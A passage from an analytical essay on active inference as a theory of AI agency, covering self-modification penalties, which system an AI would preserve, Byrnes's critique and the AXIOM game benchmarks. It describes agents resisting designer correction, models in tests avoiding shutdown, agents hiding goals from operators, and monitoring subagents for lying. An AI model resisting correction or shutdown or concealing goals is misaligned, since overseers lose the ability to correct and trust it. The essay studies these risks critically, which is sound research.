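Perfect predictors may never exist, but more ordinary cases have the same structure. Demski and colleagues mention threats and contracts. An agent that updates may wish it could credibly threaten to punish anyone who breaks an agreement, but once someone has broken it, punishing them only leaves the agent worse off.

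Updating is sometimes right. Demski and colleagues describe a variation where the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. With stakes of $10 and $100, it should pay unless the chance of being asked for money exceeds 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them.

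An expected utility maximiser that updates in the usual way also fails Garrabrant's test, so the test gives no reason to prefer maximisers to active inference agents. Garrabrant thought AI systems would probably not be updateless when people lost control of them, but he thought systems able to understand and easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless.

Expected free energy has an instability that expected utility lacks. Unlike an expected utility maximiser, an agent that minimises expected free energy sometimes strictly prefers tossing a coin between two options to choosing the better one, because it tries to match its predicted outcomes to a whole distribution.

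Suppose a diner likes soup and stew equally and would rather eat on time. Her preferences are 0.3 for each dish on time and 0.2 for each dish late. She has time to toss a coin once, but a second toss would make dinner late.

| When she scores the plans | Order soup now | Obey the first toss | Toss again and obey that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| After the first toss says soup | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.916 |

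Before the first toss, she plans to follow its result. Once the coin lands on soup, following it means having soup for certain, which is a poor match for her evenly divided preferences, so she tosses again. Dinner will now be late whatever she does. Ordering either dish scores 1.609 and another toss scores 0.916. Lower scores are better, so she keeps tossing.

A diner who foresaw this would want to bind herself to the first toss. She could do so by choosing her whole policy in advance and not rescoring it later, which would also make her pay the predictor. An engineer could build an active inference agent this way, but its stability would come from sticking to the policy, which is an addition to the theory.

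### The cost of changing oneself

Trevor Buteau's *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) gives the most developed defence of stability. Buteau argues that, by its own measure, an active inference agent is penalised more for large changes to itself than for small ones, so an agent that starts with good goals would drift away from them only slowly. Buteau doesn't claim that such an agent would never rewrite itself.

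*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* has passed peer review. Buteau's own page for the paper describes it as an accepted manuscript for AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence. The bookseller Late Knight Books (2026) lists the proceedings with a publication date of 7 October 2026.

In standard active inference, the generative model stays fixed while the agent compares plans. Buteau instead treats the model's settings as part of the hidden state, so rewriting them is an action and, like any other, has an expected free energy. This produces two kinds of penalty, which correspond to ambiguity and risk.

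The ambiguity penalty applies to changes in perception, meaning the likelihood that connects hidden states with observations. Buteau argues that an agent lacks the resources to simulate a changed successor exactly, so it relies on an estimate and remains uncertain about how the successor would perceive. Buteau claims this uncertainty grows at least with the square of the change. For example, if the agent's model gives an observation a probability of 0.5 and the successor's model gives it 0.6, the divergence between them is 0.020 nats. At 0.7, the divergence is 0.087 nats, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the penalty.

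Repeated changes in the same direction are penalized even more, because the original agent has to predict every later version from its starting point. By this formula, the total penalty for ten equal steps is seven times the total for five.

The risk penalty applies to any change that affects what the agent does. If an agent already expects roughly the outcomes it prefers, behaving differently will usually take it further from them. Buteau has the agent judge this by its present model and preferences, which makes it a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense. The justification is that the agent has no other model to judge with. But the robot with the broken charger also had only its present preferences, and it could still calculate how the outcome would score under the edited ones. An agent that can predict its future preferences can also choose by them, so the argument needs a further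 reason why it wouldn't.

Buteau tested the formulas on small simulated agents with 3 to 12 hidden states. The ambiguity cost grew almost exactly with the square of the perceptual change for all four kinds of path that the changes followed. This is a good check of the geometry but weak evidence about uncertainty. The calculation used the crudest possible estimate, in which the agent assumes that its successor will perceive exactly as it does. An agent that deliberately changes a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 knows the new number, so it isn't obvious why the agent should be uncertain about it.

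The risk penalty was largest for changes to preferences, where one would most want it. But for an agent with an accurate model, the penalty for even a radical change averaged only 0.0068 nats. Buteau's agents choose each plan with probability proportional to exp(−16G), so an agent choosing between that change and no change would keep its preferences only about 53% of the time.

Buteau's agents never made this choice, because the simulations measured the penalty for each change without letting an agent act on it. Buteau proposes an experiment in which agents choose among successors that differ from them by varying amounts. If they chose very different successors as often as similar ones, the idea that the penalty deters them would be wrong.

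The risk cost also discourages radical changes only when things are going reasonably well for the agent. Buteau calls an agent "desperate" if its own model predicts that it won't get what it prefers, which would include the robot with the broken charger. To such an agent, a radical change may look like an improvement. In the simulations, the best of a set of random radical changes lowered the predicted risk by 0.21 to 0.38 nats for desperate agents, and by no more than 0.011 nats for the others.

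Buteau thinks an aligned agent, meaning one whose preferences match those of the people it serves, should behave this way, because if it is desperate, they are in trouble too and would want it to take risks. That seems too optimistic. Even people in serious trouble might not want their AI system to rebuild itself without asking, and an agent whose preferences only roughly match theirs might become desperate about something they don't mind, such as the agent being switched off. Buteau does identify desperation combined with existing misalignment as the real danger.

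In another simulation, a system changed itself to maximize its empowerment, which Kapelko includes in the definition of agency. It mostly altered its model of how the world changes. These alterations added no ambiguity but did add some risk, which a system that maximizes only empowerment would not take into account.

### If the goals are bad

Stability is desirable only if the agent's goals are worth keeping. Buteau says that the result depends on the agent being aligned to begin with, and that the penalty applies equally to changes for the better. An agent with a mistaken model of the world would also see a penalty in helpful corrections, until its predictions failed badly enough to make it desperate.

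This could be awkward if the robot's designers made a mistake. Suppose they gave it a preference of 0.95 for running, and now want to change it to 0.05 so that it lets its battery run down when nobody needs it. By the robot's present preferences, accepting the correction scores 0.556 and refusing it scores 0.012, so it would refuse. These are the same scores that stopped the realistic robot from editing its preferences to match its forecast, so the calculation that protects a good goal from corruption would also stop designers from correcting a bad one.

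Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as a problem with realistic agents. They also point out that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to stop the learning. Similarly, if its designers make it explore in ways that lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. An active inference agent has less reason to remove its own curiosity, because information gain is part of what it is trying to achieve.

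Buteau says bad goals have to be corrected from outside, since the penalty for changing goals applies only when the agent itself chooses the change. But an agent that plans ahead may foresee that its operators plan to change its preferences. If it judges that future by its current preferences, it has a reason to stop them.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes combining active inference with large language models so that agents represent their beliefs in ordinary language, which people could inspect directly. People might then notice a mistaken preference before it did much harm, but they could change it only if the agent let them.

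Demski and colleagues suggest treating this willingness as another kind of trust. An agent would trust its operators if it did not want to prevent, encourage or otherwise influence their attempts to modify it. Stability would then be useful, because an agent with this attitude would want to keep it. But designers would have to build the attitude in before the agent could rewrite itself, and active inference does not specify which preferences would produce it.

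## From 2022: whether AI systems fall under the theory

A robot with a battery is one object in one place, and it is clear what keeping it running would mean. Most of the AI systems that people now worry about are built on language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text, and it is much less clear what such a system would preserve. To apply the free energy principle, we must specify which states are inside the system and which form its blanket. The argument about survival also requires the system to remain the same thing for long enough to have a characteristic range of states. For active inference, the system must also use its predictions to guide its actions and observe the results.

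### Where a language model ends

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights and applies them to the text so far, and thousands of computers can do this at once for different users. Developers also wrap models in software that lets them run programs, search the web and keep notes, and call the result an agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who ask how the law could identify an AI that has done harm, point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often many instances running on several models.

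| Candidate for the agent | What it senses | How it acts | Why it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | training data | only through running copies | someone stores the file |
| One running copy | the text of a conversation | the words it adds | the conversation continues |
| An agent with tools and memory | results of its commands, saved notes | commands, messages, new notes | software restarts it |
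| All running copies together | every conversation | every output | a company keeps the service open |
| A series of models | each model's training data | everything the models write | developers train successors |

The last two candidates come from the essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, which calls all the running copies of a model a "batch agent". On this view, such an agent experiences time only within a conversation, because it can't tell which of two conversations came first unless someone gives it a clock. The essay also argues, correctly, that the copies meet the independence condition for a blanket, but two alarm clocks of the same make in different cities meet it too. If neither clock influences the other, their blankets together enclose the pair. The copies belong together because they are alike, which the condition doesn't measure.

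Persistence is a problem in every row. The weights don't change while people use the model, so they persist only passively, as a stone does. A running copy does change, but the text it works on only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state and has no steady state. The path-based version of the theory doesn't require a steady state, but it also covers things heading for destruction. An agent with a memory is a better candidate because it might return to similar states for weeks, though it depends on other people's software and electricity to keep running.

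*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency that draws on Nave's work, denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent. It treats blankets as a way of redescribing systems that already organise and control themselves. An algorithm that detects blankets could not settle whether a system is any of these things, because it might pick out any row of the table, depending on which recordings someone gave it.

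In controlled tests, some current models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of some 47,000 aspens in Utah that are all one clone, raises the question of which system is preserving itself in such cases. The question doesn't arise for a person, but a running copy of a model might resist the deletion of its weights and be indifferent to the end of its own conversation. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will preserve themselves has to choose a row of the table first, and the theory doesn't determine which one.

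### Language models as atypical agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) makes the closest comparison between language models and active inference agents. It begins with training, in which a model predicts each next piece of text and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The paper compares this to perception, though of an odd sort, like hearing only other people's conversations, which switch every few minutes to another year and other speakers. If someone draws a sword and shouts about heretics, the scene might be medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game, and a good predictor would allow for all three. Kulveit and colleagues think this explains some of the false statements that models present as fact, since nothing ties their predictions to one actual situation.

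They also think that language models act, because people publish what a model writes, carry out the plans it suggests and feed its output into other software. In the theory's terms, the outputs are active states and the training texts are sensory states. Some of those texts will reflect what earlier models wrote. In 2023, however, developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of a model's outputs mostly didn't reach the next one. The loop from action back to perception was open, or at best very slow, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this the main difference between language models and living agents.

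They foresaw three ways of closing it. In the slowest, a model's published writing ends up in its successor's training data. Developers could also train new versions on conversations users had with the old one, or let a model learn continuously from its exchanges. Successive versions would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another, so the proposed agent is the series of models in the last row of the table.

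They expect models to become more aware of themselves as the loop between acting and observing the effects gets tighter, much as someone watching dozens of security cameras can find herself on the screens by waving. They also expect models to learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more like agents.

This last expectation depends on what a model's training rewards. Suppose that 60% of writers use one name for a new dish and 40% use another. A model learns these proportions but always gives the more common name when asked. If half of the next model's training text comes from this one, the more common name now appears 80% of the time. The entropy of the choice has fallen from 0.673 nats to 0.500, so the text is easier for the next model to predict. The first model has made its world more predictable, but its training never rewarded it for doing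 so, because training only fitted the weights to text that already existed. To learn to do this on purpose, a model would need training that rewards outputs for making later predictions easier.

Language models also lack an obvious source of preferences. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), their predictions reflect past text and the statistics of language, whereas an organism's also reflect the requirement that its future sensations belong to its steady state. Kulveit agreed in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that an active inference system with nothing added would just try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals also have innate expectations, called fixed priors in the literature, about their own bodies, such as a normal temperature. A language model has no body temperature, so any fixed priors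 would have to come from its training.

Kulveit told Filan that he would like to see something like a physics of intelligent systems, but thought the attempt to explain everything with the free energy principle might be too bold. He compared the state of the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which formulations were equivalent.

### Agents with tools

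By 2026, AI systems could complete the feedback loop between action and perception within a single task. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted live web search as a minimal version of this. Training has also changed. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes learning through action as important in several recent kinds of AI, including systems that play games, pilot vehicles or write programs, and presents agency as a core part of how AI systems become more intelligent.

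This loop differs from the one in *Predictive Minds*, though. An agent usually records what it learns during a task in its notes, not its weights, so the loop belongs to the running agent rather than to the series of models. When developers do adjust the weights based on how a task turned out, they generally reward success rather than accurate prediction. A coding agent that correctly predicts its program will fail makes no prediction error but gets no reward. One can still describe the process as active inference by including success in the agent's prior preferences, but those preferences then come from the developers' reward.

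Researchers can't use today's agents to confirm that the drive to change the world would emerge by itself, either. Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that developers would deliberately make models more agent-like for commercial reasons, and developers did. When a system has been trained to act like an agent, it's hard to attribute that behavior to prediction error.

### Byrnes's case against the principle

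Steven Byrnes, who moved from physics to studying brains and AI, thinks researchers can ignore the free energy principle altogether. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he accepts that the human cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, a falsifiable hypothesis that people held long before Friston. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuits that regulate the heart.

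Byrnes first argues that because the free energy principle is a theorem, anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, so using it is optional and the only question is whether it helps. He compares it with Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from the symmetries of physics. Someone who tries to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting in empty space keeps its angular momentum will more or less prove Noether's theorem along the way. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

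Byrnes uses thermostats as a test. In the language of active inference, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats, set to 20 °C and 22 °C, control one heater. If the heater runs only when both switch on, the room stays near 20 °C, and if either is enough, it stays near 22 °C. This is easy to see if one thinks of thermostats as switches. One could say that the first arrangement "predicts" 20 °C and the second 22 °C, but only after working out the result from the wiring. He makes the same complaint about a lizard that learns by reward to move between warm and cool places.

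The thermostat also shows why he wants to separate implicit from explicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and a thermostat does not. Using one word for both hides what is special about the cortex, which can build complicated models and use them to plan. Language models predict explicitly, like the weather computer, because they compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. This objection therefore weakens the claim that everything predicts more than it weakens the comparison in *Predictive Minds*.

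Byrnes also argues that perception and action need different algorithms. Someone who predicts rain learns from a dry day what the right prediction would have been, but someone who takes a job and dislikes it doesn't learn which job she should have taken. He concludes that the brain can't use the same learning method for both, and that an equation covering both makes the brain harder to understand. He may be right about the brain, but the maze agents that Nuijten and colleagues built plan with the same kind of calculation that they use for perception.

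In 2024 Byrnes added the common-sense objection that a job applicant can want a post she doesn't expect to get. This should be impossible if wanting is a kind of predicting, and he has found no answer in the literature that makes sense to him. The formula for expected free energy does allow it, since the applicant's prior preferences might give an offer a probability of 0.9 while her forecast gives it 0.05. But then her preferences are no longer a forecast, and her wants are separate from her beliefs, much as they would be in expected utility theory.

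*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* claims that none of these arguments is both valid and strong. It cites the neurons that played Pong as a concrete result of the theory. The Pong study is a fair example of the theory suggesting an experiment, since few people would otherwise have thought of punishing cells with unpredictable noise. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because he asked for an algorithm that the theory makes easier to understand, and because the cells' learning has other possible explanations.

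The reply makes a different criticism, calling active inference already "doomed" as a general theory of agency because it isn't equipped to handle contextuality. In contextuality, the answer to one question depends on which others are asked with it, so no single joint probability distribution fits all the answers, and a generative model is a single joint distribution. The reply still predicts that active inference will remain useful, as Newton's mechanics did after physicists found its limits.

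### Systems that people keep running

An exchange on an online forum produced a possible compromise about which AI systems the theory covers. One participant, who thought active inference underrated, pointed out that nearly all the agents people meet are good at preserving themselves, because the others have disappeared, but that AI might be different. Someone could connect a good predictor to a content recommendation system and have it hold some measure of users' behaviour steady. With enough optimisation power, the system might distort what people read and want in strange ways, even with no drive to preserve itself and little understanding of its own situation.

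Another participant agreed, and argued that active inference describes only agents that persist by their own efforts. On this view, a system that people build, repair and supply with power needn't minimise free energy, and is better thought of as a very capable tool, which may still be extremely dangerous. But many people most fear an AI that improves, expands and reproduces itself without help. The theory would cover that kind of AI, because it would have a boundary to maintain.

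This division is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the theory describes every agent. It also uses "covered" in the strong sense, which requires a system to work to keep itself going. In the as-if sense, the recommendation system would qualify if it had a suitable Markov blanket.

Even an AI that reproduces itself doesn't necessarily maintain itself. If each copy of a program runs for one day and starts two more before it stops, the number of copies doubles daily, but no copy does anything to prolong its own run. One could say that the whole population maintains itself, but that means picking another row of the table. Many real systems will also fall between the two categories. A company might keep an agent running because the agent earns money, and the agent might earn money partly to keep running.

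### Agents made of agents

If the boundaries of AI systems are so fluid, perhaps a theory of agency should not start with single agents. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out to combine active inference with expected utility theory in an account that would apply at every scale, from the parts of a mind to a company or a country. He thinks of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. According to one critic, he also holds that an agent needs subagents to perform robustly in hard domains, especially where it has to invent new concepts.

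His approach draws on a family of ideas known as geometric rationality, and a small example shows how these could link the two theories. Suppose that two subagents share a computer, that each wants as much of its time as possible, and that their wishes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Let x be the first one's share. An ordinary weighted sum,

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x),

is largest when x is 1, so the second subagent gets nothing. If one adds up logarithms instead,

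0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x),

the best value of x is 0.6, and both have a reason to stay in the coalition. With its sign reversed, the second sum is an average surprisal, and it is lowest when the shares match the weights. Active inference agents match distributions in a similar way, which is why the diner with evenly divided tastes preferred to toss a coin.

Ngo has also applied the idea to a puzzle about agents that reason about themselves. An agent can take $5 or $10. If it first proves that it will take the $5, then any statement about what would happen if it took the $10 is trivially true, including that it would get nothing, so it takes the $5. In Ngo's version, one subagent values the $5 and another values the $10. The whole agent chooses well only if the two reason about each other in the right way, which Ngo hopes a theory of coalitions would specify.

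The practical aim is to monitor the subagents inside an AI system for signs of lying or other unusual behaviour. Ngo admits this wouldn't be fully reliable, because low-level subagents might combine to produce behaviour that nobody would expect from watching the high-level ones. He thinks even a superhuman AI would find it hard to distort its thinking this way on purpose.

*Hierarchical Agency* similarly argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical description of agents composed of agents. Such a theory would have to treat the whole as the same type of object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

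One critic of Ngo's project doubts that a simple theory for all scales could predict the things people care about. Such a theory might explain why a company plans about ten years ahead if no competitor could bankrupt it sooner, or why the ants in a colony cooperate, but it would not explain how millions of humans build a country with a space programme. Ngo's work is still a research programme, and an engineer couldn't yet use it to find the subagents in a particular model.

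### Designs on paper

Other researchers want to build AI that falls under the theory, rather than ask whether existing AI does. In 2022 Friston and a large group of co-authors published *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, which proposes networks of active inference agents that share their beliefs with one another and with people. *Properties of current AIs* draws a safety argument from this design. If an agent stores its beliefs and goals explicitly, and its success depends only on the beliefs it shares, it gains nothing by keeping secret ones. The essay leaves open whether anyone can design a stable ecosystem with these properties. This would be difficult, because an agent could gain a great deal by hiding a goal that its operators would veto.

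In his architecture for safer AI, Wen writes the parts of a generative model in English. A prior preference might be "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence", and a language model does the reasoning. The agent assesses its free energy by discussing two algebraically identical versions of the formula until both discussions reach the same result. A disagreement would reveal a mistake, but the same language model could easily make the same mistake in both discussions. The agents sit inside one another's Markov blankets, and preferences flow inwards from the outermost layer, which holds human values. Replacing the language model creates a new generation of agent, so the architecture at least gives a clear answer to the problem of what persists.

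*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025), a companion paper, argues that active inference could free developers from designing rewards by hand. Its example is a laboratory assistant told to finish an enzyme test efficiently. When the sample turns acidic, an assistant rewarded only for speed might pour in a strong base and splash corrosive liquid. An active inference agent that preferred not to spill chemicals would measure the acidity first and then add the base slowly. The tendency to measure first does come from the theory, but someone has to give the agent its preference against spills, and a reward designer could equally well have added a penalty for them.

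Wen, who works at IBM, presents both designs as proposals. De Vries makes another proposal. His engineering account starts with robot football, in which he thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world champion robots. He wants robots to minimise free energy by "reactive message passing". The generative model becomes a network of small nodes, and each node updates its estimate when a message arrives and passes the result on. Because the nodes don't wait for a central program, a robot short of time or battery power can stop early and act on the best estimate it has. The same method would run each player and, at a higher level, the team. He says he offers no benchmark comparisons.

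### A test against reinforcement learning

The most direct measurements come from *AXIOM* (2025), which describes an active inference agent that learns simple video games from pixels. The agent groups the pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and describes each object's motion as a series of simple patterns such as falling or bouncing. It also learns what happens when objects meet. If nothing in its model explains a new event well enough, it adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components. To choose an action, it simulates many futures and scores them by expected reward and information gain.

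The researchers compared it with two strong reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains on play simulated by that model. Each system played each of ten games for 10,000 steps, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
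| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, by a very large margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied with the better rival in two others. The researchers describe its performance as higher or on par in every game, but its average in Cross and Drive was lower than both rivals' averages.

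AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) raises the concern that minimising free energy may require more computation than reinforcement learning. On these games, AXIOM is slower overall than BBF but faster than DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF, but then needs at least another 252 milliseconds to plan, while BBF has no planning stage.

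The last column of the table, which shows scores without information gain, matters most for the theory because this term separates expected free energy from expected utility. Removing it raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs, though those in Cross and Drive are clear. Without the term, AXIOM averaged more than both rivals in every game except Bounce. The researchers explain that curiosity drew the agent into situations that were informative but lost it points, though this might raise its score over a longer game. Removing the merging of components made far more difference, lowering the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

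AXIOM's advantage seems to come mainly from its assumptions about objects and its way of building a model. Both are good Bayesian engineering, and an expected utility maximiser could use them too. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the assumptions in by hand. They also designed the games, which suit the assumptions well because single-coloured shapes move along smooth paths. The two systems it was compared with improved when given more than 10,000 steps.

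The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Several work for VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference, and VERSES released both the agent and the games. The interest extends to the theory itself. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) lists the company's research laboratory among its affiliations. The code is public, so others can check the scores and try the agent on games that VERSES didn't design.
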